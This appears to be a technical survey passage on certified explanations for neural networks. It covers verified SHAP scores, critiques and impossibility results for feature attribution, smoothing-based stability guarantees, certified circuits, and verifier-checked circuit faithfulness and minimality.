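Verifiers work with continuous ranges, but a subset of features is a list of yes-or-no choices. Boetius and colleagues write each subset as a string of ones and zeros, where 1 means a feature keeps its input value and 0 means it takes the baseline value. They then let every undecided entry vary continuously from 0 to 1 and propagate linear bounds through the network. This range includes blends of the input and the baseline that correspond to no subset, so the bounds may be looser than necessary, but they remain sound. On three small datasets, this relaxation loosened the bounds far less than bound propagation itself did.

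Step 3 would be no faster than enumeration if the algorithm had to add up the weights one subset at a time. Fortunately, a branch that has settled s features, r of them included, has a total weight of

1 / ( (s + 1) · C(s, r) ),

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s. The first branch has weight 1, and one split gives two branches of weight ½. Splitting the "included" half again gives weights of ⅓ and ⅙. The total number of features does not appear in the formula.

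For the score of x1 in the small network, the only undecided feature is x2, which ranges from 0 to 0.9. The marginal effect of x1 is the output at (0.2, x2) minus the output at (0, x2). In the first neuron, linear bounds cancel the shared x2 and leave exactly 0.2. The second neuron subtracts ReLU(0.2 − x2), which lies between 0 and 0.2. One branch therefore proves that the score is in [0, 0.2]. Plain intervals don't cancel x2, so they give [−0.9, 1.1].

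Splitting on x2 leaves one subset in each branch. The marginal effect is 0 without x2 and 0.2 with it. Each branch has weight ½, so the score is exactly 0.1.

With only two features, one split already lists every subset. In larger problems, the algorithm saves work when a branch's lower and upper bounds coincide, because it is then finished with that branch, however many subsets it contains. For a linear model, the first branch is enough, because a feature's marginal effect is the same for every subset. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it may need few splits if each branch falls within one linear piece.

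### How far the bounds reach

Boetius and colleagues tested small networks on tabular datasets and averaged v(S) over 100 background examples instead of using a single baseline. The table gives median times over ten inputs on one graphics processor. "Within 10%" means the true score differs from the middle of the interval by at most 10 percent of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or reached the ten-minute limit.

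| Dataset | Features | Enumerating all subsets | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – |
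| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – |

When there are many features, an interval within 10 percent would often be too wide to show whether a score is positive or negative. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output, so with 60 features a typical score may be only a few percent of the output. In a separate test on one Sonar input with a 400-second limit, the intervals narrowed to about 1.1 percent on either side.

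The number of features does not predict difficulty well. Verified SHAP found no tight bounds on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. The network for the 56-feature lung cancer dataset had only eight hidden neurons, compared with 64 in the Sonar network. Users can spot a hard case early, because the width of the first interval correlates strongly with the number of branches needed later.

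The choice of nonlinear function also affects computing time. On the Mushroom data, exact scores took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a network using tanh, a smooth curve that is never exactly linear. For the tanh network, bounds within 10 percent took only 19 seconds.

For images, Boetius and colleagues scored blocks of pixels instead of individual pixels. They divided an image of a handwritten "2" into an 8 × 8 grid and explained the network's score for the digit 4, using a black image as the baseline. The 64 blocks have more than 10^19 subsets, but computing the exact scores took only 34 seconds because the network's output was constant over large groups of subsets. This result covers one image and one baseline, and the block scores do not show which pixels within a block mattered.

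Exact scores also let researchers check estimators on neural networks instead of trees. LeverageSHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR, a newer estimator, did well on some datasets and badly on others, which earlier tests on tree models had not revealed. On Mushroom, Default and Auto, neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR matched Verified SHAP's accuracy, even with as many samples as fitted in memory. A single run of an estimator is much faster than Verified SHAP, but 100 runs of KernelSHAP on Mushroom, enough to see how much its estimates vary, took 346 seconds.

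### Exact scores that mislead

A proof that a score is correct is a proof about an average that depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline for the small network is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0). The values v(S) are then 2 with no features kept, 1.2 with only x1, 1.8 with only x2, and 1.1 with both. The exact scores become −0.75 for x1 and −0.15 for x2, so x1 now ranks as more important, even though x2 alone is a sufficient reason for the "positive" prediction (y ≥ 0.5).

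Huang and Marques-Silva turned this kind of mismatch into a general objection. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to any minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They found classifiers for which exact Shapley values give irrelevant features non-zero scores, give relevant features zero, or rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Their argument assumes yes-or-no features, a uniform distribution over all combinations of values, and sufficient reasons that hold over the entire input space. They searched for failures among classifiers written as truth tables and reported that failures were not uncommon. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows how to construct failures without a search, by combining smaller functions into a classifier in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one.

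*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example in which an irrelevant feature gets a higher importance score than a relevant one. The model has two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2. It outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 1.5 if x2 = 1 and −0.5 if x2 = 0. For the input (1, 1), fixing x1 guarantees the output, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with x1 fixed, 1.25 with x2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. A feature's score is the average of the changes from fixing it first and fixing it second. Fixing x1 first raises the average output by 0.25, but fixing it second lowers it by 0.25, so x1 gets a score of 0. Fixing x2 first raises the average output by 0.5, and fixing it second changes nothing, so x2 gets 0.25.

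A defender of Shapley values could accept the arithmetic but reject the test. Someone who learns only that x2 = 1 should raise their estimate of the output from 0.75 to 1.25, and the score for x2 reflects that. On this view, Shapley values and sufficient reasons measure different things and need not agree. A defender could also point out that real inputs are not uniformly distributed, but this reply is weaker because a slightly different distribution would still give x1 a score close to zero.

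The objection has more force against how people use the scores. Users commonly take a score of zero to mean that a feature had no effect, but in this example the only feature that determines the output scores zero. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge such critiques and say they aim to compute a widely used score exactly, not to defend it.

### Changing the value function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) traces the failures to the value function and proposes replacements for it, while keeping Shapley's formula. A mild change replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, so v(S) is the share of inputs that keep the prediction when the features in S are fixed. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes this change as a workaround for some of the problems. A stricter change sets v(S) to 1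 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise.

The choices give the exact scores below for the small network's "positive" prediction at (0.2, 0.9). The last two rows cover all inputs in the unit square.

| Value of a feature set S | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| output y, baseline (0, 0) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| output y, baseline (1, 1) | −0.75 | −0.15 |
| share of inputs that stay positive | −0.009 | 0.291 |
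| 1 if S is sufficient, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

Scoring by the share of inputs restores the expected order, but x1 still gets a small non-zero score because fixing it at 0.2 lowers the share of positive inputs from 71.9 to 70 percent. With the sufficiency rule, an irrelevant feature always scores exactly zero, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. If it did, some minimal reason inside the larger set would contain that feature, which would make it relevant.

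*The Explanation Game* (2025) builds a new value function of this kind into a working tool. It covers models that output numbers as well as classes, by counting a numerical prediction as unchanged if it moves by no more than a chosen tolerance. For a neural network, however, each value v(S) is a worst-case claim that needs its own verifier run. The scores also don't show the direction of a feature's effect. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so no score is negative, and a rejected loan applicant could not tell from the scores whether to raise or lower a feature.

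### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) concerns the direction of a feature's effect. It considers a user who sees only a feature's score and wants to know how the model behaves when that feature changes a little. For example, the user might ask whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

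The theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

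The proof also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

Suppose two models take a single feature x, with an input of 0.5 and a baseline of 0. Model A outputs x. Model B rises from 0 to 0.7 as x goes from 0 to 0.3, and then follows 1 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 0.5 in both. But between 0.3 and 0.7, raising x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the class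 has both.

Therefore, no rule based on the score can reliably separate two kinds of local behaviour, such as increasing and decreasing. The rule's worst-case probability of being right on an increasing model and its worst-case probability of being right on a decreasing one add up to at most 1, which is what a coin flip achieves. Proving the score exact, as Verified SHAP does, would not help, because the scores of A and B are already exact.

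This is a worst case over a large class of models. Trained networks might be better behaved, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence against relying on that. For random one-variable models a·xⁿ − x, under conditions on the input and baseline, they proved that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Both methods came close to random guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

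*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem relies on complicated functions and doesn't suggest a solution. It also proves that scores for single features cannot represent even very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features. The positive result supports scoring groups, but it does not justify the usual reading of SHAP scores.

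Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times near the input. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits only what a user can infer from the score. A verifier can check every value in a range instead of only sampled points. In the small network, it can prove that y stays at or above 1.1 as x1 rises from 0.2 to 1 and x2 stays at 0.9. This answers the kind of question a loan applicant might ask, without a baseline or an importance score.

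## What do guarantees of stability add?

An explanation is stable if small changes to the input, to the features it includes or to the data used to find it don't change the result. Faithfulness requires the explanation to agree with the model, and a stable explanation can fail to do this. For example, a heat map that highlights the centre of every image is perfectly stable, whatever the network computes. Instability is still a warning sign. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an image classifier recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches that an attribution method selected, but changes its prediction to "coral reef" when three more patches are revealed.

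Methods that guarantee stability work on much larger models than verifiers can handle because they treat the model as a black box. They run it many times on randomly altered inputs or data and count the outcomes.

### Randomized smoothing

Most of these methods derive from randomized smoothing, a technique for making classifiers robust. A smoothed classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of an image x and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and one class wins more than a share τ of the votes, where τ is at least one half. That class then keeps its majority for every image within a distance

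R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share τ of the curve below it. For σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, it is 0.67 and R is 0.10. The guarantee holds because moving the image by much less than σ barely changes the cloud of noisy copies, so few votes can change. In practice the vote share comes from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

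The argument holds for networks of any size or architecture, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) presents this as the method's most important advantage. But the guarantee covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of x, and the original network may classify x itself differently.

### Adding features to an explanation

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) smooths a classifier by randomly deleting features instead of adding noise. The method keeps each feature with probability λ and otherwise sets it to zero, then averages the network's class scores over these random masks. Gaussian noise is unsuitable because adding it to a mask can partly reveal features that should stay hidden.

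The explanation is a set of selected features, with all the others set to zero. It is hard stable with radius r if restoring up to r of the unselected features to their original values never changes the predicted class. A hard stable explanation resembles a sufficient reason on a small domain, where each unselected feature is either zero or at its original value.

Revealing a feature matters only under the masks that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, each class's average score moves by at most λ. The gap between the top two classes therefore shrinks by at most 2λ per feature, and the explanation is stable up to a radius of

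r = (top score − second score) / (2λ).

With λ = 1/8 and scores of 0.7 and 0.1, r is 2.4, so the certificate covers any two extra features. Even with the largest possible gap between the scores, 1, it would cover only four. If λ is above 1/2, it covers none, whatever the scores.

Independent coin flips for n features would produce 2ⁿ possible masks. Xue and colleagues correlate the flips so that only 64 masks occur and average over all of them, which removes sampling error. The certificates are conservative. When the researchers searched for harmful changes to 250 images, the predictions often stayed the same despite changes to as much as half the image, well beyond the certified radius.

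Heavy smoothing can also reverse the prediction being explained. At the input (0.2, 0.9), the small network from the earlier sections predicts "positive" whenever the mask keeps x2. With λ = 1/4, three-quarters of the masks delete x2, so the smoothed classifier predicts "negative". An explanation with no features then has a certified radius of 2, which covers every possible addition. This certificate is correct, but the original network predicts "positive".

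#### Soft stability

Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the original network. Their measure, soft stability, replaces the worst case with a rate. The stability rate at radius r is the probability that the prediction stays the same after someone reveals a random set of up to r hidden features, with every such set equally likely. To estimate it, they draw N random sets and count how many preserve the prediction. Solving the sampling margin from the first section for the sample size shows that an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ requires

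N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of 0.1 with 90 percent confidence takes 150 samples, and an error of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes 738. The number of features does not affect the sample size.

A second formula applies when every sample preserves the prediction. If N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), then with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of the sets would change the prediction. An ε of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence requires 299 samples. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but it does not rule out exceptions. They divided each image into 196 patches and selected 49 as the explanation. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to reveal up to ten of the other patches, so a failure rate of 1 percent would allow about 10¹³ exceptions.

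Jin and colleagues compared the two kinds of certificate on explanations from LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. At λ = 0.25, multiplicative smoothing can certify a radius of at most two extra patches, and a lower λ extends the radius but reduces accuracy. The sampled certificates remained informative at much larger radii. They provide a weaker kind of guarantee over a wider range, although Jin and colleagues describe them as stronger. For example, most sets of up to ten patches contain exactly ten, so any particular patch appears in only about 7 percent of them. A patch that reversed the prediction whenever it was included could therefore leave a stability rate of 93 percent.

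Stability rates are useful for comparing attribution methods. On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP explanations were more stable than gradient-based ones, but the methods were hard to tell apart on the language model RoBERTa. Light smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or more, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

### Heat maps that stay the same

The methods above test whether a prediction survives changes to the explanation. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the explanation survives changes to the image. The method computes a heat map for each of 100 noisy copies of the image and marks the top K percent of pixels in each map as important. It certifies a pixel as important if these maps show, with high confidence, that the pixel is important in more than 75 percent of all noisy maps. It certifies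 unimportant pixels in the same way and abstains on the rest.

With σ = 0.15, the certified radius is 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows 100 values to change by 0.01 each, a change that is hard to see. Within that radius, a certified pixel keeps its majority, but its share of the votes could fall from 75 percent to just over 50. Someone who reran the procedure on the altered image might therefore have to abstain on that pixel.

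Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. In one test, they joined four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid and explained the score for one class. A good explanation should highlight the quarter that contains that class, while a random one would put only 25 percent of its important pixels there. When computed at the network's final layer, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a variant that keeps only positive gradients) had the highest share of certified pixels but located the right quarter no better than chance. On ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, their maps showed almost the same grid-like pattern regardless of the image.

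These maps were stable but wrong, and a deletion test did not reveal the error. Removing the certified pixels sharply reduced the classifier's confidence, probably because cutting a grid pattern out of a photograph disrupts the image regardless of where the important evidence is. RISE and LRP had the best balance of stability, location and deletion score. RISE measures the effect of random masks, and LRP distributes the output score backwards through the layers.

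### Circuits that survive changes to the data

To find a circuit, researchers usually start from a concept dataset, a collection of examples of one behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles. Replacing a few photographs can change which components the search selects. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by resampling the dataset:

1. Create 1,000 random subsets, dropping each example with probability p.
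2. Run the usual circuit search on each subset.
3. Keep a component if the votes show with high confidence that more than a share τ of such runs would select it. Certify it as excluded if more than τ would reject it, and abstain otherwise. Components without a certificate stay out of the circuit.

For images, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. Suppose someone removes one photograph from the dataset. In 60 percent of the runs, the random subset would have left it out anyway, so only the other 40 percent can change. A component with more than 95 percent of the votes therefore keeps at least 55 percent. With two photographs removed, the runs that cannot change fall to 0.6² = 36 percent, and the component could lose its majority. In general, the majority is safe after r edits if

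pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ,

where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The image certificates therefore cover a single edit. The paper's theorem states that certified decisions stay the same, but its proof shows only that each one keeps its majority. A component that falls from 95 to 55 percent would drop out if someone repeated the procedure on the edited dataset.

For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the certificates cover between 8 and 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. The 59-edit certificate requires p = 0.99, which leaves one prompt per subset on average. It applies to a vote among searches on these subsets, not to a single search on all 100 prompts.

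The table compares certified circuits with circuits from the usual search, each at the size where its accuracy peaks. Size is the share of channels (for ResNet-101) or connections (for GPT-2) that the circuit keeps. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. In the IOI tasks, the model must name the person who receives an object.

| Model and test | Full model's accuracy | Usual circuit | Certified circuit |
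|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% at size 70% | 95% at size 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% at size 40% | 94% at size 34% |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 100% | 100% at size 30% | 100% at size 13% |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI-Hard with distracting text | 79% | 85% at size 30% | 91% at size 30% |

The gains were smaller on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, where peak accuracy differed by at most about two points. On ResNet-101, a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 subsets did better than a single search but worse than the certified circuits, so the strict threshold adds to the benefit of averaging.

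These accuracies do not measure faithfulness. Anani and colleagues tested each image circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 percent on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, the circuits classified 94 percent of images correctly and the full model 7 percent, so on average they must have disagreed on at least 87 percent of the images. A circuit that corrects the model's mistakes does not explain why the model made them, though it may be useful. The verifier-based method of Hadad and colleagues does bound how much a fixed circuit can disagree with its network.

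The certified circuits varied little from run to run. Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds on 100 ImageNet classes. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The mean overlap was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. All 40 runs used the same photographs and the same search method, so the result shows that 1,000 subsets are enough for a stable vote but cannot reveal an error that the search makes every time.

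The procedure is also fast. Anani and colleagues stored the scores for each image and reused them across subsets, which let them find a certified ResNet-101 circuit in 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single ordinary search.

### Labels for neurons

Tools that label neurons compare a neuron's activity with a list of candidate concepts and choose the best match on a sample of images. Yan and colleagues proved that if every concept's score on the sample is within m of its true score, the chosen concept's true score is within 2m of the best on the list. For 1,000 images and 1,000 concepts, the margin from the first section was 0.073, so with 95 percent confidence the chosen label's accuracy is within 0.146 of the best.

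This guarantee is weak for neurons that rarely fire. In the simulations of Yan and colleagues, the neuron fires on 5 percent of images, so a concept that never appears agrees with it on 95 percent. Intersection over union is a stricter score. Among the images where the neuron fires or the concept is present, it is the share where both happen. Suppose both happen on 3 percent of images, the neuron fires alone on 2 percent, and the concept appears alone on 2 percent. The label then has an accuracy of 96 percent but an intersection over union of only 43 percent. Of 1,000 images, only about 70 count towards the stricter score, which widens its margin to 0.28. With 50,000 images, the margin falls to 0.04.

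Yan and colleagues measured stability by resampling the original images with replacement 100 times and relabelling the neurons each time. The table shows how often a neuron received its most common label, averaged over neurons, for two labelling tools.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | NetDissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 79% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 91% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 28% |

The method can return a set of the most frequent labels instead of just one. For ResNet-50, covering 90 percent of the runs took about three labels per neuron with CLIP-Dissect and two with NetDissect.

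Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that such a set contains the right concept. The bound assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other candidate by a fixed margin, which a user usually can't check. The margin also has to be substantial, since with 1,000 candidates and a lead of 0.01 in accuracy, the bound is vacuous even for 50,000 images. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative dataset could skew every run. And if the right concept is missing from the list, all 100 runs may give the same wrong label.

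## Can a circuit be proved to match the network it came from?

A circuit can stay the same when the dataset changes and still compute something different from the network. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to bound this difference while they search for a circuit, so the search returns only circuits that pass verification.

### Varying the input and varying the patch

An input-robust circuit stays within a tolerance δ of the network on every input in the domain Z, while the patch stays fixed. Patching robustness reverses the roles: the input is a fixed reference x, and the patch varies. If f_C(x | α) is the circuit's output on x when the components outside it hold the values α, the requirement is

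‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the network produces on some input in Z.

In the small network, y = h1 − h2, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). Within 0.1 of the input (0.2, 0.9), h2 is always zero, so the circuit containing only h1 matches the network exactly under both definitions. Replacing h2 with zero keeps the match exact up to a radius of 0.35. With the same replacement, the error can reach 0.3 at a radius of 0.5, and 1 over the whole square.

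Near (0.8, 0.2), the two definitions give different results. At that input h1 is 1 and h2 is 0.6, so the network outputs 0.4. Within a radius of 0.1, h2 lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and replacing it with zero causes an error of up to 0.8. Patching instead replaces h2 with values from 0.4 to 0.8, so the circuit outputs between 0.2 and 0.6, at most 0.2 from the network's 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.2, "h1 alone" is therefore patching-robust, even though h2 lowers the output by 0.6. Over a small region, patching robustness may show only that a component's value hardly varies, not that the component has no effect.

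The same thing happens in language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent. Replacing them with their values from other questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons matter to the answer, but Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about a particular country. Whether they belong in the circuit therefore depends on what the circuit is meant to explain, which a verifier cannot decide.

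### Running the circuit and the network side by side

A verifier normally checks the output of one network, but checking faithfulness requires comparing two. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a single larger network that contains the original and a copy of the circuit. Both halves receive the same input, and constants replace the components that the circuit leaves out. The verifier then has to prove that the two halves' outputs never differ by more than δ, which is an ordinary verification problem.

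For patching robustness, the circuit runs on the reference x while the full network runs on any z in Z. Extra connections carry the values of the components missing from the circuit over from the network. The verifier then compares the circuit's output with the network's known output on x. Adding a third branch lets the verifier prove both kinds of robustness at once, with the input and the patch varying independently.

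The joint encoding also gives tighter bounds than two separate calculations. For inputs within 0.1 of (0.2, 0.9), the outputs of the small network and of "h1 alone" both range from 0.9 to 1.3. These ranges alone allow a difference of up to 0.4. In linear bounds on the combined network, the shared h1 cancels, which proves that the difference is zero.

### How small is a certified circuit?

Every network matches itself, so a certificate is useful only if the circuit leaves a good deal out. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network that combines six components by XOR, written ⊕. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so any value combined with itself cancels to 0. The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and the components are

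v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = 0.

Most of these cancel, and the network outputs x2. A circuit keeps some of the network's components and sets the rest to zero. It is faithful if it also outputs x2 for every input.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
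| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five components breaks the match. The full network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because removing v1 breaks the match but removing v6 does not.

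Stronger guarantees of minimality require more checks. Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit, and the number of checks it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of components. Greedy search tries to remove each component once. Repeating this pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components.

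A locally minimal circuit can still be much larger than the smallest valid one. In the XOR network, greedy search removes v6 and then stops with five components, although v1 alone would be enough. To shrink the circuit further, it would have to remove v2 and v3 together, but it tests only one component at a time.

#### When one pass is enough

The deletion algorithm for input features avoids this problem because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when more features are fixed. The corresponding property for circuits, monotonicity, means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network lacks this property because the circuit {v2, v4} outputs x2, but adding v3 changes the output to x1 ⊕ x2.

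If monotonicity holds, one greedy pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a component c only if removing it breaks the match at that stage. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit without c. Adding components to this smaller circuit would rebuild the circuit the search rejected when it tried removing c, and by monotonicity that circuit would also be faithful. But it was rejected because it did not match the network, so no such smaller circuit exists.

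Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds when a circuit must be input-robust on Z and patching-robust on a domain Z′ that contains Z, provided that the network's activations on Z′ are closed under concatenation. Closure means that if one part of the network takes its values from one input and another part from a second input, some single input in Z′ produces the whole combination. When a component joins the circuit, it follows the actual input, while the components still outside follow the patch. Closure ensures that the smaller circuit has already passed a test with this mixture of values.

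Closure is very hard to satisfy. The small network fails because h1 can be 0 and h2 can be 1, but no input produces both. Depth makes this harder because the first layer determines every neuron in the second. First-layer values from one input can therefore occur with a second-layer neuron's value from another only if that neuron has the same value on both inputs. So closure requires every neuron after the first layer to be constant on Z′. Trained networks will rarely satisfy this, and Hadad and colleagues do not check whether theirs do. Their certificates of faithfulness don't depend on closure, but the claim that one pass gives a subset-minimal circuit does.

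#### Blocking sets

A blocking set is a group of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. With monotonicity, a group is a blocking set whenever removing it from the full network leaves a circuit that no longer matches the network. A hitting set contains at least one component from every blocking set. Every faithful circuit is a hitting set, so the size of the smallest hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, as it is for sufficient reasons.

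The small network is monotonic even though it is not closed under concatenation. If the input and the patch both range over the whole square, removing h1 can cause an error of 2, and removing h2 can cause an error of 1. With a tolerance of 1, only h1 is indispensable, and h1 alone is the smallest circuit. With a tolerance of 0.5, each neuron is a blocking set by itself, so only the full network stays within the tolerance.

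Hadad and colleagues listed blocking sets of up to three neurons in a 34-neuron MNIST network, using 50 images. This took thousands of verifier runs per image. No certified circuit was smaller than the lower bound on circuit size, and greedy search sometimes found a circuit of exactly that size. These results are consistent with the theory, but without monotonicity the bound is not guaranteed.

For one image, the search removed every component and the empty circuit still passed. A patch from a nearby input reproduces nearly the same output, and the region was small enough that patches alone kept the output within the tolerance of 2. Hadad and colleagues excluded this case from their results.

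### Results on four image networks

The main experiments used classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and a network for TaxiNet, a set of synthetic runway images for guiding a taxiing aircraft. The components were neurons for MNIST and filters for the other three. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image.

Each circuit had to explain three images, which came from the same class in the classification tasks. One version of the greedy search checked the tolerance only on those three images. The other used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the tolerance held throughout a small region around each image. Both set the components left out of the circuit to zero. The table shows average circuit sizes and how often the sampled circuits were input-robust.

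| Dataset | Components in the network | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that hold | Size of certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits pass verification because the search keeps only circuits that do. Finding a circuit by sampling took less than a second. The percentages exclude the 1 to 5 percent of sampled circuits on which the verifier timed out.

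The comparison overstates the advantage of certification, because three images are a very weak test. Also testing random or adversarial points around each image would have ruled out many of the bad circuits without a proof. Even so, the sampled circuits were fairly close to the certified ones. On MNIST, an average of about four neurons appeared only in the certified circuit and about one appeared only in the sampled circuit.

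Larger regions need larger circuits. When the MNIST radius rose from 0.01 to 0.05, certified circuits grew from 16 to 29 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits held at the larger radius. On TaxiNet, doubling the radius to 0.01 left almost all eight filters in the circuit. As with sufficient reasons, some of this growth may come from the verifier's 45-second limit per query rather than from the network.

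For patching robustness, certified circuits were again about the same size as those from sampling. On MNIST they had 17 neurons, compared with 20 for zero patching, probably because values from nearby inputs disturb the network less than zeros do. On CIFAR-10, with a strict tolerance of 0.1, they kept 66 of the 72 filters, so they barely simplified the network. Circuits from zero or mean patching passed the patching test in 33 to 63 percent of cases, but the CIFAR-10 figures exclude the 31 percent of checks that timed out.

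#### What the tolerance allows

The definitions compare whole outputs, but the main experiments on classifiers compared only the logit of the correct class, which is the raw score the network gives that class before converting scores into probabilities. The proof therefore doesn't limit how much the logits of other classes can differ, and a circuit could pass while predicting another class.

The tolerances were also generous. On GTSRB, the circuit's correct logit could differ from the network's by up to 5, enough to multiply or divide the odds of the correct class by about 148 if the other logits stayed the same. On MNIST the tolerance was 2, and tightening it to 0.5 increased the average size of a certified circuit from 16 to 22 neurons.

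The size of a certified circuit depends on the measure of faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with a rule that the correct class must keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. The certified circuits averaged 12 neurons under this rule, compared with 28 when every logit had to stay within 4 of the network's. Each of these circuits has a valid proof, so a reader needs to know the measure before treating the size as a fact about the network.

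### When several circuits match

A proof that one circuit matches the network does not rule out other matching circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly on the test data. They could interpret each of these circuits as logic gates in more than 500 ways on average.

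The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

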